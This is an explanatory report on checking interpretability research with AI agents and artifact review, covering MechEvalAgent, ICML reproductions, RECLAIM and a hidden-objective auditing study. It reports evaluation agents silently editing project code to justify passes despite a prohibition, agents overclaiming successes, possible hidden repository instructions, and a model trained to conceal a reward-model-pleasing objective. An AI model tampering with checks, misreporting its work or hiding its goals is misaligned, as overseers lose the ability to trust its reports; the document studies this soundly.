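*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence on interpretability. It presents MechEvalAgent, a group of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code that evaluates interpretability projects by running their code.

The agents start with a plan, which gives the project's goal, hypothesis and method, and a report of the results. They also receive the code and data, with a walkthrough that explains them. Researchers rarely publish a plan, so for projects by people Bai and colleagues took the goals, claims and methods from the paper. The agents then work through a checklist of yes-or-no items:

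| Check | What the agents do | One of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Compare the plan, code, results and conclusions | Do the conclusions match the recorded results? |
| Reproducibility | Run the code, then repeat the experiment from the plan and code | Does each block of code run without error? |
| Generalisability | Try the finding on another model, new data or a related task | Does the finding hold in a new model? |

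The agent that repeats the experiment cannot see the original report, so it cannot copy the published numbers from it. Another agent compares the old and new results and looks for signs that the first agent relied on its memory of a well-known paper. To test generalisability, an agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. A failure on another model does not necessarily count against the original claim.

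Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed each time. This rule catches faults that a single run would miss, but it also gives the agent more chances to fail a sound item by mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, independently on each run. With seven reproducibility items and three runs, a flawless project would fail at least one item about two-thirds of the time.

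That matters for the headline results, in which over 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility item and 80% failed at least one coherence item. Some of the failures were also early coding errors that the project fixed a few blocks later. Small faults are common, but these figures don't show that nine in ten projects are unreliable.

### What the agents and the experts found

People wrote only ten of the 30 projects that MechEvalAgent evaluated. An AI research agent produced the other 20, of which half replicated known circuits and half were open-ended studies of questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. In the reproducibility check, a fresh session of the same model repeats the work, so it may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the project.

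Three human experts applied the same checklists, also running the code and testing generalisability. The two sets of findings overlap as follows:

| | Experts found it | Experts missed it |
|---|---|---|
| MechEvalAgent found it | 67 | 51 |
| MechEvalAgent missed it | 20 | Unknown |

If all of these are real faults, the agents found 118 of the 138 and the experts found 87. But some of the 51 that only the agents reported are differences of opinion. For example, the agents often marked repeated code as redundant where the experts did not. If the two searches were independent, about 15 faults were missed by both (20 × 51 / 67). The true number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for experts to see are often hard for agents too.

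One of the agents' better finds was the undisclosed use of only the first 20 examples in the code for a replication about how a model predicts acronyms. The human expert had noticed nothing wrong. The project reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's output and the full model's, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72.

In another project, on the name-completion task in GPT-2, the research agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit. But the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. In a third project, the agent claimed to have found the circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although removing that circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the network.

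The faults in the human-written repositories were more ordinary. One repository, for a method of erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two analyses in the paper. Another contained a notebook that would not open because its closing brackets were missing. The experts found both faults as well.

The experts were better than MechEvalAgent at identifying what a number referred to. In a study of how models handle several languages, the research agent reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across the whole task. An expert noticed that the figure came from translation alone, but MechEvalAgent did not. The experts also made mistakes. One criticised a project for switching to a larger version of GPT-2 without explanation, when the code did so only if the first model failed to load.

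Bai and colleagues then tested how much running the code had contributed. The full system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for two limited versions, one that could read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Random guessing would give about 50% on yes-or-no items. The comparison is slightly unfair to the limited versions because some items cover whether the code runs, which an agent cannot know without trying. Both limited versions also marked too many items as failed.

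The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for those and under 30 minutes for most of the others. At 3.35 hours each, human experts would need about 18,000 hours to check all 5,355 papers that ICLR accepted for 2026, or one hour per reviewer if reviewers could split the work evenly. But many of those papers would take longer to check than an interpretability study of a small model.

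### Authors as judges, and agents that edit the evidence

The three experts co-wrote the MechEvalAgent paper, and only one of them assessed each project. Nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed, so the 80% is hard to interpret. The agents are as good as a second expert if experts typically agree on 80% of items, but a good deal worse if experts agree on 98%. The same three people also rated the quality of the agents' findings at more than 4.7 out of 5, after reading the output of one run. They may have judged the system generously because they helped build it.

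More worryingly, the evaluation agent in early runs sometimes changed a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited edits. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. Even so, the agent occasionally ran only selected functions instead of the whole code, or silently altered the copy it was running.

An agent that repairs code while testing it can turn a failed reproduction into a success without mentioning the repairs in its summary. Readers can check for this by comparing the code that ran with the released code line by line, which a standard tool does in seconds, but only if the agent publishes the code it ran as well as its verdict.

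### The ICML 2026 open reproductions

The largest trial so far took place in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Participants published logbooks, which record the commands, outputs and findings for each claim. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days.

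| Result | Share of papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% | About 1,135 |
| Fully reproduced | 12% | 266 |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% | About 510 |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 11% | 242 |

A paper can appear in several rows. The 51% includes any paper with at least one claim that held up, even if nobody tested the others, so it is not the share of papers that reproduce. The remaining 49% cannot all be counted as failures, because in many of those cases participants lacked the code or data, or ran the experiment on too small a scale to decide.

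A single language model, GLM-5.2, read the logbooks and graded every claim. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers instructed it not to rely on a logbook's own assessment, and they re-verified every claimed falsification, some of which turned out to be wrong.

The judge could assess only the experiment that a participant chose to run. In a reply to ProCreations, who came second in the competition, another user counted the public verdicts again and found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical result stated for values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 itself at 60 network widths and found that the result failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, where the result held, and dismissed a miss at 0.66 as slow convergence.

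Each verdict was reasonable given the evidence in its logbook, but the two do not deserve equal weight, because a single genuine counterexample at 2/3 refutes the result as stated, however many other values work. To find out whether the paper is right, a reader has to compare the experiments in both logbooks.

The scoring also affected what people did. Hugging Face awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a small-scale reproduction and none for an inconclusive result. Awarding the same points for confirmation and refutation was sensible, since it gave participants no reason to prefer either. But they had a strong reason to cover many papers quickly. The top two finishers had 363 and 352 logbooks on the board, or almost 19 a day each, which leaves little time to read any paper closely.

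Small-scale runs, which the organisers called "toy" runs, do not count as verified, so they lower the 51% figure if the judge recognises them. The guide from ICML 2026 Agent Repro allows them only when the real experiment is unavailable or infeasible, and requires participants to label them. Another rule may raise the figure. Participants could replace a paper's proprietary model with a similar open one and still earn full credit, provided the model was not the paper's research contribution. This makes sense for a paper about software that could run on any model, but it would change the question for an interpretability paper, because the attention head that the authors describe does not exist in the substitute.

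People confirmed some of the faults that agents had reported, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and scores distorted by padding, the filler tokens that make inputs the same length. In another case, the original experiments had been too short for the counterexamples to appear. By the time Abid wrote, some authors had confirmed findings about their papers and begun making corrections, a better response than critics got in most of the disputes over accepted papers.

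### A deception probe that nobody tested

Abid's totals cover all of machine learning, with no separate rate for interpretability. One logbook on a safety-relevant interpretability paper shows that a toy run can provide little evidence about a paper's claims.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* examines what happens when developers train a model against a probe that detects deception. The model may become honest or learn to hide its deception from the probe. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, investigated this by sending five maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's public interface, which gives no access to the model's activations or training. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved two of the problems.

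Three of the paper's five claims are marked inconclusive in the logbook because testing them would require training a model. The other two are marked as toy-scale results, and one of them, that weak penalties lead models to evade the probe, is described as "directionally consistent" with the maths answers. The experiment involved no probe, training or deception, so those answers have no bearing on the claim, and all five claims should have been marked inconclusive.

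These verdicts are the participant's own, and one poor logbook among thousands is weak evidence about the rest. But a developer who looked up the paper and saw that somebody had tried to reproduce it could easily trust it more.

### An audit of the best ICML papers

SAI, a company co-founded by MechEvalAgent co-author Chenhao Tan, tried a more systematic approach at the same conference. In July 2026 it used agents to review all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, fewer than 1% of submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight.

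In *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, 程 (2026) gives the same counts out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, but goes too far in describing the other 58 as impossible to reproduce. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced, or 42–50% excluding experiments that SAI did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Many failures came from missing files and broken software, and four papers depended on models that are no longer online. 程 also points out that a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud.

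One of the more specific faults was in a paper whose main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. The released version had trained 6.31%. An agent can check that kind of claim by counting the trained parameters.

SAI estimated that fully rerunning one of these papers would cost a median of about $8,900, and that 17 of them would cost more than $100,000 each. Most interpretability experiments on small public models would cost far less. Checking only the smallest experiment that supports a paper's main claim can also cut the cost substantially. RECLAIM did this, and its average attempt cost $12.

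### Why agents fail to reproduce papers

In September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 for RECLAIM. For each paper, they fixed in advance one result to reproduce, how closely the agent had to match it and how much computing time the agent could use. Four agents each tried every paper once, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from logs and output files.

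| What the authors had released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 33 | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 33 | 15% |

Interpretability papers that study a public model and release their code would belong in the top row. Even there, the best agent failed on most papers, although Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed that the necessary files were available. They sorted the 400 attempts by what happened:

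| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file, such as another version of the model | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
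| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the release | 9 |
| Unclassified | 28 |

Only the 76 attempts in the second row give any reason to doubt a paper, and some of those may be due to a different random seed or hardware. In 224 others, or 56% of the total, the agent itself went wrong. Lack of computing power was rarely the reason, since the average failed attempt used 29% of its allowance.

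A failed re-run by an agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers are faulty and that an agent reproduces 41, all of them sound. It fails on the other 59, including the 10 faulty ones. A failure then raises the chance that a paper is faulty from 10% to only 17%. A success is more informative, as long as someone confirms that the agent ran the experiment and did not copy the answer.

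The agents' own reports are a poor way to confirm it. They claimed 128 successes, while the grader accepted 73 (one of which has a different label in the table). MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and earned 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, was too modest, claiming 19 and earning 27. The grader was not perfect either, though its verdicts matched those of human graders fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of real successes that a grader accepts with the share of its accepted successes that are real.)

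These success rates probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and developers have begun to train agents for this task. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model that directs other coding agents and outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replications it had not seen in training. An automatic judge supplied the reward during training, and Hughes reports that its assessments agree with human ones. This matters because an agent trained against a weak judge could learn to write convincing replications instead of correct ones.

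### Agents that specialise in interpretability

Mechanist is a system of agents that proposes and tests explanations of how AI models work. It has a library of 32 interpretability methods. One of its agents checks whether each reported number comes from a completed experiment. If a conclusion passes this check, the same agent tests it again with other methods, datasets or models, a step that authors often leave to their critics.

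*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) tested how reliably its system carries out experiments by having it reproduce 16 existing papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 scored the results separately, and Mechanist did better than Claude Code and an earlier system, AI-Scientist. This is encouraging about agents' ability to use the methods, but it provides little evidence about whether the 16 papers are right, because this kind of test assumes the published results are correct.

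Mechanist also produces new claims for others to check. In Pythia-1B, a small public language model, it reported that switching off a single attention head cut accuracy on questions about what another person believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on related questions stayed at 71%. Another agent could easily repeat that measurement. Deciding whether "belief head" is the right name would take new prompts and some thought about what else the head might do.

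### Which faults agents find and which they miss

Agents can find many problems without running anything. For *ReproRepo*, researchers gave agents a paper and its code, and checked whether their ten likeliest problems included those that users had reported on GitHub. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, cost $1.26 per paper and achieved these results on ICLR 2026 papers:

| | Found the same or a related problem | Found the same problem |
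|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one match | 89.7% | 59.7% |
| All reported problems | 58.1% | 25.4% |

A related problem might concern the same evaluation script but a different point of failure, so the agents were good at telling people where to look and much worse at identifying the exact fault. They did best on visible failures, but more than half of the problems users had reported were silent errors in the set-up, where the code runs without any warning.

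The agents seldom reported a problem that the authors had already fixed, with a false-positive rate of 3.5% for Codex with GPT-5.5. This rate does not show whether the other problems they reported were real. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, provides better evidence. Their system, AuditOwl, examined 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers and reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 that had code. Machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the paper and the code.

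An agent that compares a paper with its script has a fair chance of noticing when the two disagree, for example when the paper names one attention head and the script patches the neighbouring one. AuditOwl's low error rate suggests that reviewers should take such warnings seriously. It is unknown how many faults AuditOwl missed, so reviewers should put less weight on a short list of warnings as evidence that the code is correct.

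Agents are less dependable when the code does what the paper describes but the problem is in how the result is interpreted. Abid concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long-run behaviour and judge qualitative results. MechEvalAgent showed the same weakness on a small scale when it failed to detect that +0.13 came from translation alone.

The generalisability check might not expose a bad explanation either. In the landmark example, an agent could swap in other landmarks from Paris and Rome, get the same result and never try one in Marseille, which would tell city apart from country. None of these evaluations measured how often agents think of a test like that.

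## Would artifact review make safety-relevant interpretability claims more reliable?

In artifact review, a committee appointed by the venue confirms that a paper's code and data are available, that the code runs and, at the highest level, that it reproduces the reported results. This would make checking routine, whereas agents, volunteers and critics choose which papers to check. Many conferences in systems, security and software engineering already use artifact review, so there is some evidence on how well it works.

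### How artifact review works

Most of these conferences award badges defined by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and authors choose which to apply for. The definitions below come from sysartifacts, a website with the rules that systems conferences use, and from *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). The last column applies each definition to the landmark example, in which patching one attention head recovered 75% of an effect.

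| Badge | What it certifies | In the landmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive | Anyone can download the script and prompts |
| Functional | It is documented, consistent, complete and usable | The script runs and prints a score |
| Reusable | It is also well structured and easy to adapt | Users can easily swap in other heads or prompts |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifact | An evaluator runs the script and gets about 75% |
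| Results Replicated | Other people obtained them without the authors' artifact | Someone writes new patching code and gets about 75% |

ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, so readers can misread older badges. A "replicated" badge from before May 2020 means what "reproduced" means now. ACM's definition of "replicated" also differs from that of Pineau and colleagues, who would call running newly written code on the same data a test of robustness.

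Artifact review committees usually start work after a paper's acceptance and do not talk to its reviewers. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2025) describes two conferences that introduced committees in 2017. At ACSAC, evaluators exchange messages with the authors for a month, and the authors can fix problems as they arise. At WiSec, authors submit a virtual machine and the committee tells them whether it worked. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX expects artifacts to be available when authors submit the paper, but still checks them after conditional acceptance.

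To award the Results Reproduced badge, evaluators try to obtain the main results within an agreed tolerance, using the authors' setup or a comparable one (sysartifacts, *Available Badges*). Deciding whether a deviation matters is harder. According to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), the criteria describe what each badge means but not how to verify it, so evaluators rely on their own experience.

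Hicsonmez and colleagues summarise the system at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR). Its badges show that authors have released their data, their code or both, or that somebody has independently reproduced the work. JAIR also publishes reproducibility reports, in which researchers present a public implementation of an earlier JAIR paper and test its results. A new implementation can also catch coding errors, but JAIR depends on volunteers to write these reports, whereas a conference committee checks every submitted artifact.

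### Do badged artifacts still run?

In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to run 97 artifacts that had earned the Results Reproduced badge, each within about an hour and without contacting the authors. Twelve had disappeared or lacked essential parts, and another 23 needed hardware or software that the team did not expect most researchers to have. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran.

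That is 44% of the total, or 69% of those the team could fairly test. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), a news article about the study, adds that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active work, and that three artifacts had stopped working within four months of their evaluation. The team did not test whether the papers' claims were true.

Olszewski and colleagues compared artifacts at different badge levels. They had collected 2,009 papers from four security conferences between 2013 and 2023, and allowed an hour to get each artifact working, or ten hours if it had to train a model. These are their results for ACSAC and WiSec after the committees began:

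| Highest relevant outcome | Ran | Did not run | Needed unavailable resources or too much time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors did not submit it for review | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Available | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Functional | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Results Reproduced | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The pattern is encouraging, but only about 20 artifacts had the Available badge and 22 had Results Reproduced. Authors also decide whether to submit their code and which badge to request, so some of the difference probably reflects how careful they already were. Within ACSAC, reviewed artifacts were between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than unreviewed ones (95% confidence interval). At WiSec the interval ran from −18 to 27 points, which is compatible with no benefit. ACSAC's month of repairs may explain its better result, though the conferences also differ in other ways.

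Some badges were wrong by the time the team checked them. One paper had badges for availability, function and reproduced results, but the only code online produced supplementary figures. Another had an Available badge and an empty repository. In contrast, one paper had only a Functional badge, perhaps because its authors had not applied for more, but the team reproduced all its claims.

Software engineering has similar problems. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 650 hours on 100 artifacts from ICSE, the field's leading conference, and got 40 fully working. Fourteen of those 40 reproduced the original results. Not all of the artifacts had badges, so these results don't measure how often artifact review fails. However, users reported that they could not run one artifact that had been certified as both available and reusable.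 *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found problems with software versions in 41.7% of badged papers from 2024 and 50% of those from 2025, though its sample had only 63 badged papers.

This is partly because artifacts become unavailable over time. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that up to a third of the artifacts from a given year had become inaccessible, and argues that a single check before the conference is not enough. Artifacts can also depend on things their authors do not control. Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) describes an award-winning study of website cookies in which 14.9% of the original web addresses no longer worked. An interpretability paper that uses a hosted model to label its features has the same weakness, because the provider can retire the model.

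### Did badges change what authors do?

The evidence that badges lead more authors to release code is weak. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2023) studied machine-learning papers at the four most prestigious security conferences and found no significant difference in how many artifacts were available before and after the conferences introduced artifact review committees. However, artifacts that had passed through a committee worked more often than those that had not.

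Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, use this study as evidence against artifact review and leave out the second finding. But it should not carry much weight, because the 2025 paper acknowledges that the earlier one had too little data on committees for a meaningful statistical test.

Code sharing was rising regardless of artifact review. Across the four conferences in the 2025 study, two of which had no artifact review committee, the share of papers with artifacts rose from 3.3% in 2013 to 50.2% in 2023. Badges may do more to keep code online than to get it released. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* cites research that links the Available badge to long-term availability but finds no general increase in a paper's visibility. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Living Artifacts*, think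 artifact review has improved availability and quality but has not yet led researchers to build on one another's code.

### What interpretability would gain, and at what cost

Many machine-learning repositories would fail a basic check. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) found that only 39.2% of the repositories it examined from ICML 2024 papers had either of the two usual files that list the software a project needs, though some of the others may have listed it elsewhere. A committee could get such gaps fixed while the authors still remember how their code works. In the LICO case, an exchange like ACSAC's might have produced the missing training loop.

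Working code also makes later criticism easier. Because Saxe and colleagues had already reproduced the compression result with the original code, they could change tanh to ReLU without first ruling out mistakes in a reimplementation. For interpretability, easier criticism may be a bigger benefit than the badge.

The obvious objection is that artifact review would take too much of reviewers' time. EuroSys, a systems conference, needed 98 people on its artifact evaluation committee in 2025, and such committees typically assign each person one to three artifacts. If each person evaluated two papers and each paper had one evaluator, ICLR would need about 2,700 people for its 5,355 accepted papers. Reviewing only papers that make interpretability claims would be manageable. If there were 150 of these (an invented figure) and each took the 6.5 hours that Muttakin and colleagues averaged, the work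 would take 975 hours, or 13 hours each for 75 people.

Anonymity is a problem only if the check happens before acceptance, when it could affect the decision. ICLR hides authors' identities from reviewers, and code can reveal them through usernames, file paths and edit history. A committee that needs a month of discussion with the authors would need an anonymous channel. OpenReview already provides one for reviews, so this seems solvable, but somebody would still have to remove identifying details from every repository.

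False assurance is harder to fix. Keita and Homan point out that the Functional and Reusable badges show that code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit working code and report numbers from a more favourable run. The Results Reproduced badge partly addresses this, because evaluators compare their own numbers with the published ones. But they do not check what the numbers mean, and a reader who sees "reproduced" next to a claim about deception in a language model could easily think that somebody had confirmed the claim.

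Badges also leave out other properties that users may take for granted. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the guidelines do not cover insecure code or vulnerable dependencies. Olszewski and colleagues found an artifact that turned off one of the computer's security protections and never restored it.

Finally, badges might change which questions people study. In the discussion summarised in *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (2023), participants worried that students would avoid work that could not earn all three usual badges. In interpretability, that could push students towards small public models and away from the large models for which the safety questions are most pressing.

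### Code-first review and lighter checks

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, June 2026) proposes that conferences examine a paper's code before reviewers read the paper. Authors would submit their code and data with a short manifest that lists each claim and the script, metric and baselines that support it. An AI system run by the conference would then build the software, run the experiments, audit the code and write a report for the reviewers on how well the evidence supports each claim. Authors could correct the code or the manifest but could not edit the report. People would still decide whether to accept the paper.

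Chen's example is an invented paper about scheduling network traffic. The system accepts the claim that the method reduces delays, but only for the synthetic traffic in the tests. It marks a claim about lost data as partly supported, because a rival method crashed in one run and the tests used too few random seeds. No script tests the third claim, that the method works on real 5G networks, so the system marks it as unsupported. The same treatment would suit interpretability, where a paper may test the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum and then make a claim about landmarks in general.

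The system would also log every repair it made to the code, which addresses the silent edits that Bai and colleagues saw MechEvalAgent make. Chen is cautious about agents, citing two benchmarks on which the best agents scored 21%, but the figure for one of them, CORE-Bench, is out of date.

Nobody has built the full system yet. Chen lists several ways it could go wrong: the AI system could report errors that authors did not make, it could follow instructions hidden in a repository, and some experiments would cost too much to run in full. Authors could appeal a false report. A less obvious weakness is that authors write the manifest. If they list no random baseline, or a very weak one, the system may run everything they declared without detecting the problem. Still, a conference could require the manifest now and add the AI system later, which is roughly the first step in Chen's plan.

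Hicsonmez and colleagues proposed a lighter requirement in September 2026. They think reviewers cannot be expected to check whether a whole codebase matches a paper. Authors would instead submit the logs of their main experiments, along with what reviewers need to recompute the scores. Reviewers would say whether this material agreed with the paper, and the conference would publish their rating beside the paper. Authors with a good reason not to provide the material would have to explain it.

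This takes much less work than artifact review and would happen before the decision. A company that cannot release a model could still release logs and outputs. But Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the output files, and that a good rating would not certify the data, the training or the authenticity of the results. Logs would also be less useful for some interpretability papers. Training an SAE or a probe leaves a record of how its error fell, but a patching experiment on an existing model involves no training and may leave little more than the final scores.

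Keita and Homan offer a way to make forgery harder. Their software, K-Veritas, monitors an experiment and records the code, settings, hardware use and results. An independent service then signs the record with a key the authors do not have. The software also counts the runs it monitors, including failed ones. In the min-p dispute, this count would have shown that the authors tuned their own method more than its rivals, unless they did some of the tuning outside the software. The signature confirms only that a result came from a particular run, so a script that patches the wrong head would still receive a valid signature.

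### Which faults would these checks catch?

Five kinds of fault are common in the disputes over published results. The table gives a judgement of how each proposal, as written, would deal with them. "Artifact review" means the full process up to Results Reproduced.

| Fault | Example | Artifact review | Code-first review | Log and metric checks | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing code | LICO's training loop | Yes | Yes | No | Running the whole experiment from a clean start |
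| Wrong inputs | Stories cut too short to answer questions about them | Only if an evaluator inspects the inputs | Probably, if the paper describes the inputs | Unlikely | Printing what the model received and comparing it with the paper |
| Dependence on one setting | Compression with tanh but not ReLU | No | It might vary the seed, but probably not the design | No | Rerunning with one design choice changed |
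| No random baseline | High scores for SAEs with random parts | No | Only if the conference requires one | No | The same measurement on a matched random counterpart |
| Over-reading | Calling a head's signal "city" when it could be "country" | No | Sometimes, if no script tests the claim | No | New prompts on which the rival explanations disagree |

Artifact review helps most in the first row and little in the last three. Those three rows include most of the interpretability disputes in which the published numbers held up: compression, grid cells, the suspect direction in GPT-2 and the algorithms for combining permutations. All of that work could have earned a Results Reproduced badge if the authors had supplied working code.

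A venue could ask its committee to do more. An evaluator could print the first ten inputs in a few minutes and would need little skill to notice a story cut off in the middle. Changing a design choice takes longer and requires judgement about which choice matters. The authors are better placed to do that, so a venue might ask them to vary the setting they consider most likely to break the result and report what happened.

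### How much confidence should a pass add?

Suppose 100 papers make interpretability claims, of which 60 are sound, meaning that the explanation is right as well as the numbers. Suppose that artifact review passes 95% of the sound claims and 60% of the unsound ones. These figures are invented, but the second should be fairly high, because an unsound explanation often comes with code that works. Then 57 sound claims and 24 unsound ones pass, and the chance that a claim with a badge is sound is

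(0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.81 ≈ 70%.

The badge raises confidence that a claim is sound from 60% to only 70%. A failure would change confidence more, lowering it from 60% to 16%, because only three of the 19 claims that fail are sound.

Making the review gentler on good papers would hardly help. If every sound claim passed, a badge would mean 71% instead of 70%. What matters is how many unsound claims get through:

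| Unsound claims that pass | Chance that a claim is sound after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 43% |
| 60% | 70% | 16% |
| 30% | 83% | 10% |
| 10% | 93% | 8% |

A random-baseline requirement could move a venue down this table. Suppose half of the 24 unsound claims that passed describe a score that a random counterpart would also reach. If the venue requires a clear margin over the baseline, those 12 claims fail. The share of unsound claims that pass then drops from 60% to 30%, and 83% of the claims that earn a badge are sound.

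The requirement would also fail some sound claims, such as those with small effects or too few prompts to establish a margin. If it reduced the pass rate for sound claims from 95% to 85%, 81% of papers with a badge would still have sound claims, but nine sound papers would fail instead of three. A venue could avoid some of this harm by requiring authors to report the margin and its uncertainty without setting a threshold. Readers could then judge whether a margin as small as the one for SAEs is meaningful.

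Authors should not have free choice of baseline, since a weak one would make their result look stronger than it is. The venue would need a short list of acceptable comparisons: heads at a similar depth for patching, random or untrained networks for probes and SAEs, and patching the whole state for a learned direction. Even so, a random-network baseline would not have settled the permutation dispute, because it would have matched neither explanation.

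Nobody has measured the real pass rates. In the disputes that became public, the share of unsound claims that would have passed looks closer to 90% than 60%, but that sample is biased because critics have little reason to write a paper about code that doesn't run. The difference in reliability matters more when a developer relies on several claims. If a safety argument depends on three independent claims, each with about a 70% chance of being sound, the argument holds only about 35% of the time. If each claim has about an 83% chance, it holds about 56% of the time.

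### Claims about models that outsiders cannot open

All of these checks require that someone outside the company can run the experiment. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the models' weights private, so outsiders can send prompts to the models but cannot read or change their activations. Without that access, they cannot patch or probe the activations or train an SAE on them.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal its reason for doing so. It also exploited the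 other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of pleasing reward models.

| Team | Access | Work before the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and SAEs | 1.5 researcher-hours |
| 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | 31 researcher-hours |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | 10 researcher-hours |
| 4 | Prompts only | Not found in more than 70 researcher-hours |

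The fastest team used SAEs, but its success did not show that they had revealed hidden knowledge. The team's one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features were active, and found one linked to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues then used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning. One of the invented documents came up 20th among millions of texts, even though the search used a small public model and not the model under investigation.

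This comparison served the same purpose as a random baseline, and the researchers ran it on their own headline result. The search did not explain the whole result, because when the input was examples of the strange behaviour, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, it usually failed and the SAE still led to the right documents. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help an audit in principle, but that they would need more blind trials to know whether it does in practice.

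The fourth team's failure is weak evidence against audits by outsiders, because it was only one team and may not have failed for lack of the weights. Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model. Its advantage was the training data, which it searched for suspicious words it had got the model to produce. For some audits, access to the training data might help outsiders more than access to the activations.

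### The open replication

Outsiders could not repeat any of this on the original model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model and its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They built it from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Marks and Treutlein were co-authors, so this was not an independent confirmation, but the release lets other people carry one out.

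The main result held. The Llama model exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, and it kept its objective secret from an automated interrogator. Two other results did not carry over:

- In the original, getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation exposed the biases in 1.2% of samples, and getting it to complete a description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama model.
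- The original model exploited a newly described bias much more often when a news article attributed it to reward models than when the article attributed it to someone else. The Llama model showed only a small difference, within the margin of error.

Neither discrepancy refutes the original findings. The replication used a different underlying model and a simpler training method, so it is unclear which change caused the discrepancies. An artifact committee checking the released Llama model would not resolve this, because it would only confirm the numbers for Llama.

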